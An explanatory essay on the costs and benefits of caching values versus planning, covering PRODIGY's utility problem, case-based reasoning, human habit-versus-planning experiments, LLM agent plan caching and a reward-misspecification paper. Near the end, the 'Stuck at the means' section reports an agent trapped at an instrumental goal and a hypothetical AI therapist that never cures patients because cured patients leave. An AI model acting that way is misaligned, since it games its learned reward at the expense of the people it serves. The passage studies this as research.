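A planner that cannot tell which options are promising must try them all. If it has b choices at each step and the goal is d steps away, it examines about b^d nodes, where a node is one situation along one possible course of action. Francis and Ram use this blind search as the baseline for measuring what a learning system saves in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*.

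Suppose the robot has four choices at each step and plans ten steps ahead. It examines 4^10, or about 1.05 million, nodes, which takes 20 seconds at 52,000 nodes a second. If it has cached values for the situations it can reach after six steps, it can stop there, look up the value of the rest of the afternoon, and examine only 4^6, or 4,096, nodes. With b choices at each step, a cached value that removes k steps divides the work by b^k, which here is 4^4, or 256.

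This ratio makes the benefit look larger than it is, because s measures the time saved and the robot only had 20 seconds to save. The number of nodes it avoids is

b^d − b^(d−k) = b^d × (1 − 1/b^k)

With four choices per step, the term in brackets is already 0.75 when k is 1, and it never exceeds 1. The table converts the time saved into reward at the robot's average rate of 0.1 units a second.

| Steps removed (k) | Nodes examined | Planning time | Saving (s) |
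|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 20 seconds | 0 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 5 seconds | 1.50 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 1.25 seconds | 1.88 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.08 seconds | 1.99 |

The depth of the full search has a much larger effect than the number of steps removed. If the robot has to plan 12 steps ahead, the full search takes 16 times as long, or 320 seconds, and removing one step saves 24 units instead of 1.5. Other things being equal, caching is most worthwhile for subgoals that the agent could otherwise evaluate only by a deep search.

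Learned knowledge can also reduce the number of choices. If the robot learns to ignore one of its four options at each step, it examines 3^10, or 59,049, nodes, about 18 times fewer than before. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, treats rules about which options to ignore as complementary to stored sequences of actions, because the rules make the search narrower and the sequences make it shallower.

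All these figures are upper limits because they assume the agent would otherwise search blindly. A planner that is already good at ignoring bad options examines far fewer nodes, so a cache saves it less. Estimating s for a real agent requires comparing its planning time with and without the cached item.

### PRODIGY and the utility problem

After solving a problem, PRODIGY, a planning program from the 1980s, worked out why some choices had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into control rules. For example, a rule might make a robot planner reject any route through a locked door. In *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) wrote that the total benefit of applying such knowledge must outweigh the total time spent testing whether it applies.

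Steven Minton found that learning could make PRODIGY slower. At every node, the program had to compare all its rules with the current situation to see which applied. As the rules accumulated, this matching began to take more time than the rules saved. Researchers named this the utility problem.

Minton's solution was to estimate the utility of each rule and discard those with a negative score:

utility = (average saving × application frequency) − average match cost

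The application frequency is the share of checks in which the rule applies. Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds of search when it applies, but it applies at only one node in a hundred and takes 1 millisecond to check. Its utility is 50 × 0.01 − 1, or −0.5 milliseconds per check, so on average the rule slows PRODIGY down.

In the notation of the payoff formula, the application frequency is n/N. Multiplying Minton's measure by the number of checks, N, therefore gives ns − Nm, which is the payoff formula without the staleness loss and the set-up cost, K. The measure omits staleness because PRODIGY derived its rules by proof from a complete and correct description of an unchanging domain. It omits K because PRODIGY applied the test to rules it had already learned, like the robot deciding whether to keep a note it has already written.

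Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. According to Zito-Wolf's review of Minton's 1988 book, the program typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules it solved problems two to three times faster, nearly as fast as with handwritten rules. The measured speedup was consistent but modest, and Zito-Wolf notes that the results do not clearly show it growing with problem size, as it should if the rules narrow the search at every step.

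PRODIGY's estimates of s were also crude. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, explain that PRODIGY estimated a rule's saving from a single example and credited the rule with that amount every time it applied. It also ignored interactions between rules. If the robot has two notes that each spare it the same 20 seconds of planning, the notes together save 20 seconds, but separate tallies would add up to 40. Because of these shortcuts, PRODIGY could end up with a set of rules that made it up to ten times slower than having no rules.

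Gratch and DeJong's own system, COMPOSER, estimates s and m for many candidate rules from one run. It solves each training problem without following the candidates, but records where each would have applied. For each rule, it then adds up the time spent on paths the rule would have avoided and subtracts the time spent checking the rule. It adopts a rule only when the average over several problems is reliably positive. After adopting a rule, it discards its statistics on the remaining candidates, because their savings depend on which rules are already in use.

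COMPOSER produced better results than PRODIGY's own test in all three domains that Gratch and DeJong tried. In one domain, it adopted no rules, while PRODIGY's test accepted harmful ones. COMPOSER makes training slower because it has to check candidate rules without benefiting from them. That extra work belongs in K in the payoff formula.

Predicting which rules will help would take less computation than measuring them. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) argues that PRODIGY's success depends on finding nonrecursive explanations, in which no subgoal depends on another subgoal of the same kind. Clearing a block at the bottom of a pile is recursive, because the planner first has to clear the block above it, and so on up the pile. A rule learned from a pile of three may fit only piles of three, so it rarely applies. However, Gratch and DeJong built a system that adopted every nonrecursive rule, and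 it did worse than COMPOSER, which suggests that an agent still needs to measure what each rule saves.

A single learned rule can also take longer to check than the problem takes to solve without it. In 1996 Kim and Rosenbloom studied a program that looked for short paths on a grid. It averaged 0.46 seconds per problem without learning and 1.42 seconds with learned rules. The original search worked through separate parts of the problem one by one, but the learned rule combined all their conditions into one long list. Matching that list meant trying thousands of combinations that the original search never considered. When Kim and Rosenbloom kept the parts separate within the rule, the average fell to 0.34 seconds.

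### Checking at every step or once per problem

A planner can reduce the computation spent on checking its memory by searching it less often. Francis and Ram compared PRODIGY-style systems, which check their rules at every node, with case-based systems, which store whole solved problems. A case-based system searches its memory once at the start of a new problem, retrieves the most similar old problem and adapts its solution.

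Let C be the number of nodes a planner examines without learned knowledge, and C′ the smaller number it examines with it. Let R be the ordinary work at each node, and m the cost of one search through memory. Without learned knowledge, solving a problem takes CR. A planner that checks its rules at every node needs C′(R + m), so the rules help only if

C′(R + m) < CR

which rearranges to

m < R(C − C′)/C′

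A planner that retrieves one case per problem pays m only once, so it needs m + C′R. The case helps if

m < R(C − C′)

This limit is C′ times higher than the limit for rules, so it is much easier to meet. Suppose a planner has four choices per step and a goal five steps away, so C is 1,024 nodes. Learned knowledge reduces this to 64 nodes (C′), and the ordinary work at each node takes 1 millisecond. Checking the rules must then take less than 15 milliseconds per node, while retrieving a case can take up to 960 milliseconds. If the planner needs 0.1 milliseconds to compare each stored item with the current situation, rules stop helping at 150 items and cases at 9,600.

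Even a case library can grow too large. The planner still has to work through the steps of the solution, however good the stored knowledge is, so the saving is limited. But if the computer compares stored items one after another, m grows without limit as items are added. Francis and Ram also assume that adapting one step of an old solution takes about as much work as one step of ordinary search. If adaptation takes more work, cases lose some of their advantage.

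Better ways of finding stored items can slow the rise in m. Kim and Rosenbloom cite later work in which a program learned more than a million rules and still used them efficiently. Today's software can look up an exact match in about the same time however many entries it has. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, measured lookup times for a store of plans. As the store grew from a hundred entries to a million, the time to find an exact match rose from 13 microseconds to 56, while the time to find an approximate match rose from 57 microseconds to 148,000.

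### How often the battery note can be irrelevant

The robot faces PRODIGY's problem if it looks at its battery note before every decision. With p at 0.05, each use of the note gains 1.5 units, not counting the looking. If the note is relevant to one decision in twenty, the robot looks twenty times per use, which takes 20 × 0.1 = 2 units. It therefore loses 0.5 units per use and never recovers the 15 units it took to set up the note.

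| Looks per use | Cost of looking per use | Net gain per use | Caching pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | from the 11th use |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | after 15 uses |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | after 30 uses |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0 | never |
| 20 | 2.0 | −0.5 | never |

Making the note more accurate would not solve this, because even a note that was always right would save 2 units per use and take 2 units to look up, leaving nothing to offset the set-up.

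A signal for when to look at the note helps if it takes little computation. For example, if the battery gauge alerts the robot when the charge falls to half, the robot can ignore the note until then. It then looks at the note only slightly more often than it uses it, and the net gain per use returns to almost 1.4 units.

### Whether people count planning complexity as a cost

People may avoid planning because it takes effort as well as time. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (2018), Kool, Gershman and Cushman tested this by making planning more complex without changing the rewards. They ran four online experiments with about 100 people each.

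The participants played a game much like the spaceship game in Held and colleagues' study. In easy rounds, they chose among three ships, each of which always flew to the same planet. In hard rounds, they first chose between two space stations. Each station led to a different pair of ships, which flew to the same planets as in the easy rounds. A player who relied on habit therefore had to learn a value for each station as well as for each ship.

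Kool and colleagues scored each type of choice on the same scale from habit (0) to planning (1). In the first experiment, the average was 0.70 in easy rounds and 0.50 for the choice of station in hard rounds. It rose to 0.71 when players in hard rounds then chose a ship, with only one step left to plan. Hard rounds had four possible routes and easy rounds had three, so the drop seems to come from having to think two steps ahead, not from having many more nodes to examine.

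Players might have planned less in hard rounds because they couldn't work out the longer routes. In the second experiment, they had more training and ten seconds for each choice instead of two. There were also 12 test rounds in which the game told them which planet held a prize of 200 points, more than twenty times the usual maximum. The average was now 0.82 in easy rounds and 0.69 for the choice of station. The drop persisted among the 54 players who chose correctly in every test round, so at least part of it seems to reflect unwillingness rather than inability.

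The test rounds can't rule out inability altogether, because only six of them were hard. Someone who finds the right station 90% of the time would get all six right about half the time. Players were also told which planet to aim for in the test rounds, while in ordinary rounds they had to remember which planet was currently best.

In the third and fourth experiments, planning no longer earned more than habit. People still planned less for the choice of station than in easy rounds, averaging 0.47 against 0.61 in the third experiment and 0.50 against 0.61 in the fourth. The second and fourth experiments differed mainly in whether planning earned more than habit, so comparing them shows how people respond to the benefits of planning. The averages were about 0.2 lower in the fourth experiment, both in easy rounds and for the choice of station, so the gap between the two stayed about the same.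 We would expect this if people subtract the effort of planning from its expected benefit, as the payoff formula does.

The effects were small to moderate, between about 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. These effects show that people respond to the complexity of planning, but not how much reward an extra step is worth to them, and so don't provide a value for s. Kool and colleagues also leave open how people know planning will be hard before doing it. Simulating the plan would take the effort they want to avoid, so they may rely on a cached estimate of how hard it was before.

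### Savings from reuse in language-model agents

Agents built on language models often take many seconds to plan but only a fraction of a second to look something up, so reuse is more likely to be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues' system uses a small model to reduce each request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation", and looks for a plan stored under that keyword. If it finds one, a small model adapts the plan to the new request. If not, a large model makes a new plan. When the new plan succeeds, the system removes the names and numbers and stores the rest as a template.

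Their measurements on 100 questions from FinanceBench, a test about company finances, can fill in most of the payoff formula, with seconds in place of reward. The system found a stored plan 46 times. Total planning time fell from 1,813 seconds to 1,012, so each reuse saved about 17.4 seconds. Extracting a keyword took 0.42 seconds for each of the 100 questions. Making the new templates took 216 seconds in total, or about 4 seconds each. The net saving is therefore

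46 × 17.4 − 100 × 0.42 − 216 ≈ 542 seconds

The measured saving was 534 seconds, or 27% of the total time. Small changes in other steps account for the difference between this and the calculated saving. The two figures are close because s comes from the same measurements, but the calculation shows where the time went. Looking in the cache took only about 5% of the time that reuse saved, while set-up took 27%.

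The sum leaves out wrong answers. With room for one template, the system reused a plan for 2% of questions, answered 92% correctly and cost $3.97 to run. With room for a hundred, it reused a plan for 46%, answered 85.5% correctly and cost $1.86. The larger cache therefore saved $2.11 but gave about 6.5 fewer correct answers, a saving of about 32 cents per lost answer. If a correct answer is worth more than that to the user, the larger cache loses more than it saves. With so few questions, some of the drop in accuracy may be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues found similar accuracy whether or not the system had reused a plan.

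Looser matching saves less money for each correct answer lost. When the system also accepted keywords more than 80% similar, it saved another 71 cents and lost 2.5 more correct answers, or about 28 cents saved per lost answer. When it accepted keywords more than 60% similar, it saved a further 22 cents and lost six more, or less than 4 cents saved per lost answer.

Zhang and colleagues report that their system cut costs by 50% on average across their benchmarks while keeping 96.6% of the accuracy of a baseline in which a large model planned every time. Some of the saving comes from using a smaller model to plan when a template is available, but the templates also help. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the small planner alone answered 19.4% correctly for $3.16. With templates and occasional help from the large model, the system answered 37.0% correctly for $16.27, almost as many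 as the large model, which answered 37.6% correctly for $69.02. These experiments used models from 2024, so the prices are out of date.

The utility problem can still occur in such systems. If Zhang and colleagues' system never finds a reusable plan, extracting keywords and making templates add about 1.3% to the bill. They add much more to the waiting time, because the system takes about 4 seconds to make each template. With room for only one template, the system took 2,233 seconds to answer the 100 questions, 14% longer than with no cache.

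Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *MeCo*, a system for teams of robot arms. MeCo stores successful plans for simulated tasks such as making sandwiches and packing groceries. When a new task is similar enough to an old one, it adapts the old plan without calling a language model. As the store of grocery-packing plans grew, planning time first fell, then rose once there were more than about 30 plans, because finding a suitable one took so long. When no stored task was similar to the new one, MeCo was about 6% slower than planning from scratch.

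With a mix of similar and different tasks, MeCo used 73% fewer tokens on average than four methods that plan every task with a language model. Planning time fell by 64% to 78% on three of the tasks but by only 5% on packing groceries. The success rate also rose by about 29%, because MeCo stores only plans that have worked, while the language model often makes a bad plan when it starts from scratch. Using the cache therefore leads to better choices than planning does, so L in the payoff formula is negative on average.

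MeCo still had to adapt its cached plans. When Wang and colleagues made it replay old movements exactly, almost none of the replays succeeded, so the language model had to plan nearly every task anyway, and the process took longer than it would have without a cache.

An agent can also reuse facts. *Reuse, Don't Recompute* (Patel and Patel, 2025) describes ENGRAM-R, which turns long conversations into short statements of fact and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. On LoCoMo, a test with conversations of about 600 turns, the model read 88% fewer tokens and wrote 72% fewer reasoning tokens than when it was given the whole conversation every time. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 77.5% to 75.6%. It improved on questions that combine several facts or depend on dates, but fell on questions about a single fact or general knowledge.

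On a selection of questions from LongMemEval, which has much longer conversations, reasoning tokens fell by 78% and accuracy rose from 38.0% to 59.8%. The baseline is weak because the model struggled to find what it needed in more than 100,000 tokens of text. The token counts cover only the answering stage, not the work of a second model that sorted the conversations into memory beforehand, so they measure s but not K.

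*Sleep-time Compute* includes that set-up work in one of its comparisons. Models that worked through the background to a mathematics problem in advance needed about five times fewer tokens to match the accuracy of models that saw everything at once. The average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower with ten questions about the same background than with one, but preparing in advance was less favorable with only a few questions. These costs weight a token generated while the user waits ten times as heavily as one generated in advance. With equal weights, it would take more questions to recover the cost of preparation.

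Preparation also helped less when the models could think for longer. On the school-level mathematics problems, models with a large token budget did slightly better without the prepared notes, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material. The same happened on a software task in which agents had to find which files to edit.

| System | What it reuses | Test and baseline | Computation saved | Accuracy |
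|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Plan Caching | Plan templates | Several benchmarks, against a large model planning every time | 50% of cost | 96.6% of baseline |
| MeCo | Robot plans | MeCoBench with mixed tasks, against four language-model planners | 73% of tokens | Success up about 29% |
| ENGRAM-R | Facts from conversations | LoCoMo, against reading the whole conversation | 88% of tokens read, 72% of reasoning | 75.6%, against 77.5% |
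| Sleep-time compute | Inferences about background text | Two sets of mathematics problems, against reasoning only after the question | About 80% of tokens while the user waits | Same |

Agentic Plan Caching and MeCo store plans, and the other two systems store facts or inferences. Because none of them stores the value of a subgoal, their measured savings can't simply serve as s for a cached value. A stored plan can replace nearly all of the planning for a task, while an agent with a cached value still has to compare it with the alternatives and work out how to reach the subgoal. A stored fact makes planning faster, but the agent still has to make all the decisions.

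A cached value may save less computation per use than a stored plan but apply more often. MeCo needed about 500 stored plans before it could make almost any sandwich in its test, because each plan fits only similar arrangements of ingredients. The value of a charged battery could be useful in all of those tasks and many others. To measure s for such a value, researchers would need an agent that stores the value of a subgoal, such as access to a test server. They would also need to count the tokens the agent uses to work out that value from scratch.

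## Estimating the loss from acting on a stale value

The staleness loss, pL, is the hardest term in the payoff formula to estimate. An agent can measure how long its planning and lookups take, but it usually can't tell that a cached value has misled it, because finding out would require the planning it skipped. The examples so far use assumed values of p = 0.05, meaning that the battery note misleads the robot in one use in twenty, and L = 10, meaning that each wrong choice loses 10 units.

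### Three sources of error

The world may have changed since the agent stored the value. If the robot's battery has aged and drains twice as fast, a top-up at half charge might now be worth 30 units, while the stored value is still 12. The task may also have changed, as when the family moves the heavy vacuuming to the mornings. Finally, the value may have been wrong from the start, perhaps because the robot learned it on four unusually busy afternoons. Such a value isn't strictly stale, but acting on it does just as much harm, so p has to include this case.

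These errors follow different patterns over time. Changes in the world accumulate, so if there is a 1% chance each day of a relevant change, the note has a 26% chance of being out of date after 30 days. Changes of task depend on what the robot is doing today, so they can affect a note written yesterday as easily as one written last month. An error made when the robot first learned the value stays the same until the robot relearns it, and will return if the robot relearns the value from the same unusual afternoons.

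Suppose that 2% of notes are wrong when the robot stores them, that 5% of afternoons involve an unusual job, and that the three sources of error are independent. The chance that a note is inaccurate after t days is then

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99^t

which is 7% on the day the robot writes the note and 31% a month later. This growth is the reason to refresh cached values on some schedule.

One change can make many cached values wrong at once. Kool and colleagues give the example of a blocked road. A planner updates one part of its map and every later plan accounts for the change, but an agent that relies on cached values has to relearn each affected value through experience. If the family moves the charging dock upstairs, all the robot's notes about charging may become wrong on the same day, so a long run of good results from many notes is weaker evidence than it looks.

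### When an inaccurate value misleads

The 7% and 31% above are the chances that the note is inaccurate. The robot is less likely than that to choose wrongly, because an inaccurate value does no harm unless it changes the choice. Let V be the true value of a top-up, V̂ the cached value, and c the value of the alternative, here the 10 units of work the robot gives up by going to the dock. The robot loses nothing if V and V̂ are on the same side of c, and loses the difference between V and c if they are on opposite sides.

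| Cached value | True value | Error | What the robot does | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 48 | Goes to the dock, correctly | 0 |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | Goes to the dock, wrongly | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | Goes to the dock, wrongly | 10 |
| 9 | 40 | 31 | Keeps working, wrongly | 30 |

The robot loses nothing from an error of 48 units in the first row, but loses 1 unit from an error of only 2 units in the second. When the robot knows the value of the alternative, the loss from a single choice can't exceed the error, so a small error leads to a large loss only if the robot repeats the mistake. A robot that makes the second row's mistake every day loses 365 units in a year.

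The staleness loss also depends on how far apart the options are. Suppose the note's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 units. If the two options differ by only 1 unit, the robot chooses wrongly 42% of the time, but the average loss is 0.42 units per use. If they differ by 15 units, a wrong choice loses 15 units but happens only about once in 700 uses, so the average loss is 0.02 units. The average loss is higher at an intermediate difference of 4 units, where the robot chooses wrongly 21% of the time and loses an average of 0.85 units per use.

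To estimate p, the robot can occasionally read the note and also plan afresh, then count how often the two methods lead to different choices. It compares choices rather than values because an error in the value is harmless if it doesn't change the choice. Suppose it does this 100 times, at 2 units each, and the choices differ five times. Its best estimate of p is 5%, though anything from about 2% to 11% is plausible. This range is precise enough here, because when L is 10 the note remains worthwhile until p reaches 19%. The five disagreements also give the robot its first evidence about L.

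### A game in which planning barely paid

In the two-step task, the standard way to measure how much people plan, cached values were often inaccurate, but acting on them hardly ever lost players much reward. Players first choose between two options, shown in some versions as spaceships. One ship flies to a red planet 70% of the time and to a purple planet otherwise, and the other ship does the reverse. On each planet, players choose between two aliens, each with some chance of giving them treasure. These chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

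Suppose the ship that usually goes to the purple planet flies to the red one instead, and the player finds treasure there. A player who relies on habit will favor the same ship next time because it led to a reward. A player who plans will favor the other ship because it is more likely to go to the red planet. We would expect planners to collect more treasure.

They don't, as Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, showed by simulating players who ranged from pure habit to pure planning. Whatever learning speed and degree of randomness they gave the players, planning made almost no difference to the reward. They found five reasons:

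- The aliens were too similar. Their chances of giving treasure differed by about 17 percentage points on average, so a wrong choice lost little.
- The chances drifted so slowly that habit could keep up. Very fast drift wouldn't have helped planners either, because then nobody could learn which alien was good.
- Planners often ended up on the wrong planet, since each ship missed its usual destination 30% of the time.
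- Planning affected only the choice of ship. Both kinds of player chose between aliens in the same way, and with two aliens on each planet, there was often a fairly good one on either.
- Each visit produced only a win or a loss, which says little about an alien's true chances, so planners were working from poor estimates.

Kool and colleagues then changed all five features, producing the game that Held and colleagues later used. In this game, every ship has a fixed destination, and the one alien on each planet gives between −4 and +5 points, an amount that drifts quickly. They simulated all 32 combinations of the five changes. No single change strengthened the relationship between planning and reward much, but all five together made it about 230 times stronger.

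About 400 people recruited online then played 125 rounds of one game or the other. In the old game, the correlation between how much people planned and how much they earned was 0.10, which could easily be chance. In the new game it was 0.55. The fitted lines run from pure habit to pure planning:

| | Original game | Redesigned game |
|---|---|---|
| Points per round with pure habit | 0.52 | 0.58 |
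| Points per round with pure planning | 0.525 | 1.25 |
| Median reliance on planning, from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The difference between the first two rows is a rough measure of pL, the reward people lose per round by using cached values instead of planning. It is about 0.002 points in the original game and 0.67 in the redesigned one. When Kool and colleagues adjusted for some players having more generous aliens than others, the figures were 0.01 and 0.51. These figures come from comparing different people, and those who planned more may also have paid more attention. The simulations avoid this problem because the simulated players differed only in how much they planned, and their results show the same pattern.

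People also planned more in the redesigned game, as we would expect if they respond to the loss from relying on habit. But the new game differed in other ways that might have made people more careful, such as letting players lose points.

### Raising the stakes

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, separated these explanations by varying the stakes within each game. At the start of every round, a cue showed players whether that round's rewards would be worth the normal amount or five times as much. The computer chose the stakes at random.

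Multiplying the rewards by five multiplies L by five and leaves p and the effort of planning unchanged. For the robot, this would lower the highest tolerable p from 0.19 to 0.038. People who weigh the effort of planning against its benefits should therefore plan more when the stakes are high in the redesigned game, but not in the original game, where pL is so close to zero that multiplying it by five makes little difference. People who simply try harder when there is more to win should plan more in both games.

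Among the 98 people who played the redesigned game, median reliance on planning rose from 0.65 in low-stakes rounds to 0.87 in high-stakes rounds, an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Among the 100 people who played the original game, the median rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the upper quartile fell from 0.83 to 0.66, and the average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference in the effect of stakes between the two games was statistically reliable.

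Players of the original game had noticed the cue. In both games, high stakes made people more consistent in choosing the option they rated higher. Players chose more carefully in the original game but didn't plan more. These figures come from a model that let every aspect of play change with the stakes, so that a change in care would not be mistaken for a change in planning.

In a later study, *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, 205 people played a version of the redesigned game with the same fivefold stakes. They also planned more when the stakes were high, and their performance score rose from 0.18 to 0.31.

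The stakes experiments count against theories in which people choose between habit and planning only by how reliable each is. Multiplying the rewards doesn't change how accurate a cached value is, so on those theories it shouldn't affect the choice. People seem to take account of L as well as p, though they probably don't calculate either. Kool and colleagues suggest that people remember how much reward each way of deciding has brought in a given task and subtract something for the effort of planning. This would let them estimate pL from experience, without working out each time what planning would have recommended.

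### Inherited preferences in fruit flies

An animal's inherited preferences resemble cached values that it can never refresh. A fly born preferring one kind of food benefits from its ancestors' experience, but if that food has since become harmful, the preference will mislead it. The fly could instead learn from its own experience, but that can also mislead it.

Suppose an inherited preference points to the better food in 80% of generations, while a fly's own experience points to the better food 70% of the time. The preference is the better guide, even though it is sometimes wrong. If experience were right 90% of the time, learning would be better, as long as it didn't take too much time or energy. So a changing environment favors learning only if experience is a more reliable guide than the preference it replaces.

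Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this with fruit flies. They bred the flies for 30 generations in environments that differed in how fixed the best action was across generations and how reliable a fly's experience was. Burns and Saltz (2024), in *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, describe the training method, in which experimenters add bitter quinine to one type of habitat and let the flies sample it freely. A fly that learns will then avoid that type.

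Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) found in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* that learning evolved under some combinations of the two variables and unlearned behavior under others. A second experiment, over 40 generations, varied the reliability of smells and colors separately. Flies from environments with reliable smells became better at learning about smells than colors, and the reverse happened where colors were reliable.

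This is evidence from real selection that a cached value should be judged against what the agent would do without it. But the experiment doesn't compare caching with planning, because what a fly learns about bitter food is also a cached value, only more recent. The flies were in effect evolving to rely on either an old cache or a new one.

### Rare losses and clustered losses

The average loss L can be badly wrong when most mistakes are minor and a few are disastrous. Suppose the robot has another note, for evenings, that values a top-up at 4 units. This is less than the 10 units of work it would give up, so the note keeps it away from the dock. Let s be 2, m be 0.1 and p be 0.05, as before. When this note misleads the robot, it usually loses 10 units. But once in every 50 such mistakes, the robot goes flat on the cellar stairs after everyone has gone to bed, and loses 2,000 units. The average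 loss is

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 49.8

and the staleness loss is about 2.5 units per use, more than the 2 units of planning that the note saves.

The robot is unlikely to find this out in time. After 400 uses it will have made about 20 mistakes, and there is a 67% chance that none of them left it on the stairs. In that case it would estimate L at 10 and conclude that the note gains 1.4 units per use, when the note actually loses about 0.6. An agent can't learn from experience about losses that appear only after its training has ended. To estimate a rare loss, it needs another source of information, such as a model of what happens when the battery runs out.

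Mistakes may also be more common when a wrong choice would lose more. Suppose that a wrong choice would lose 5 units in 90 of every 100 uses and 100 units in the other ten. The note misleads the robot in 2% of the ordinary uses and 32% of the important ones. Overall it misleads the robot in 5% of uses, so p is still 0.05. A wrong choice would lose an average of 14.5 units over all 100 uses. Multiplying this by p gives a staleness loss of 0.7 units per use, and the note appears worth keeping.

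The correct staleness loss is

(1.8 × 5 + 3.2 × 100) / 100 = 3.3

This is more than four times as much and turns a net gain of 1.2 units per use into a net loss of 1.4. The mistake was to average over all uses, when L is the average over only those uses in which the note misleads the robot. L will often be the larger of the two averages, because a note learned on ordinary days is least accurate on unusual ones, such as emergencies.

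### Stuck at the means

Another difficulty is that one wrong value can affect every later choice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which an agent slightly overvalues a means, never reaches the end it serves, and receives the lowest possible average reward.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it chooses to move, it has a small chance ε of reaching the instrumental goal at each step, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M. After that it returns to the common state.

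Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal, and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 units in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best it can do.

Now suppose the agent is trained on a reward that is mistakenly 5 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal and correct everywhere else. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 units of this mistaken reward per step, while continuing to move earns 105 units per round trip, or 1.03 per step. An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step.

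The agent stays at the instrumental goal if the reward there is greater than εM / (1 + ε). In this example, the terminal reward M is 100 and the threshold is 0.99, so the agent would stay even if the instrumental reward were 1 instead of 5. With M at 20 and ε at 1/15, the threshold is 1.25. The instrumental reward, still a twentieth of M, is then 1, so the agent moves on as it should.

Marklund and colleagues study reward functions that AI systems learn from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. In a common training method, people compare short clips of behavior, and the system assumes they judge only the rewards within each clip. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the system learns to reward states for their value, which includes everything they may lead to. The paper proves that,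 under its model of human choice, a system trained on unlimited comparisons of single steps learns a reward equal to the value, apart from a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

In the three-state example, the instrumental goal is worth 97 units more than the common state because it is one step from the terminal goal. When M is 100 and ε is 0.01, a mixture of 98% true reward and 2% value is about enough to trap the agent. The paper proves that any fixed proportion of value, however small, will trap the agent if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

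The proof covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily remain in a high-value state with low reward. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed the ladder and stayed at the top. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment may begin by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute. If the learned reward is high for these early successes, the therapist could keep producing them without ever curing the patient, since a cured patient would leave.

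An agent's cached values work somewhat differently from rewards, which count again at every step, because a value estimates all the reward still to come. An agent with accurate cached values would not get stuck in the example, because at the instrumental goal it would compare the value of staying, 97, with the value of the terminal goal, 99, and move on. Similarly, the household robot can rate a full battery highly without sitting on its dock all day, as long as charge is not part of its reward.

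But the margin in that comparison is only 2 units, so the agent would stay if its cached value for the instrumental goal were 3 units too high. An agent that is still learning would soon correct this error, because each step there brings a reward of −1 and leads to no better state, which lowers the cached value until the agent leaves. Planning again from scratch would also correct it. Neither works when the reward itself is wrong, because the agent would then conclude from both learning and planning that staying is best.

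An agent that neither learns nor replans will stay at the instrumental goal and lose about 2 units per step compared with the best policy. After 1,000 steps, an error of 3 in the value has led to a loss of almost 2,000 units. When a wrong choice returns the agent to the same decision, an estimate of L has to include the loss at every step until something corrects the value.

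## Deciding when to trust, refresh or bypass a cached value

The payoff formula gives the average gain from a cached value over many uses. Each time its battery reaches half charge, the robot still has to decide whether to act on the note or plan afresh. It also has to decide how often to rewrite the note when nothing seems wrong with it. Any rule for these decisions has to be quick, because a rule that takes 20 seconds to apply uses up all the time the note saves.

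### Using the more certain estimate

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain estimates an action's value both by planning and from a cache, then acts on the more certain estimate. In their model, each estimate is a probability distribution over possible values, and the more certain estimate is the one with the lower variance, meaning its values are less spread out.

A planner can use a new fact at once in every plan it affects, as in the example of the blocked road, but the effect of a new reward spreads back through cached values only one state at a time. In Daw and colleagues' simulations, planning was therefore the more certain method early in training.

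With more training, the cached value could become more accurate than planning. Daw and colleagues assumed that each step of a search adds some error, because real planners skip some possibilities, while recalling a stored value adds none. Suppose a robot's cached value has a variance of 9 and each step of planning adds 2. A four-step plan has a variance of 8, so the robot follows the plan, but a five-step plan has a variance of 10, so it uses the cached value.

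This accounts for the usual finding that lightly trained rats stop pressing a lever once the food has lost its value, while heavily trained rats carry on. It also accounts for two exceptions. First, after pressing the lever, a rat has to put its head into a food tray, and this last action stays sensitive to the food's value even after long training. In the model, this happens because evaluating the last action takes one less step of search. The evidence for this exception is weaker, since the effect in the main experiment was significant only when several groups of rats were pooled. Second, rats that can choose between a lever and a chain, each producing a different food, also stay sensitive to the food's value. Their experience is spread over more actions, and the model gives old experience less weight because the task may have changed, so the cache never has enough recent data to become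 the more certain method.

This rule doesn't save computation, because the robot has to finish its 20 seconds of planning before it can compare the two variances. The rule also ignores how much depends on the choice, although people in the stakes experiments planned more when a round was worth five times as much.

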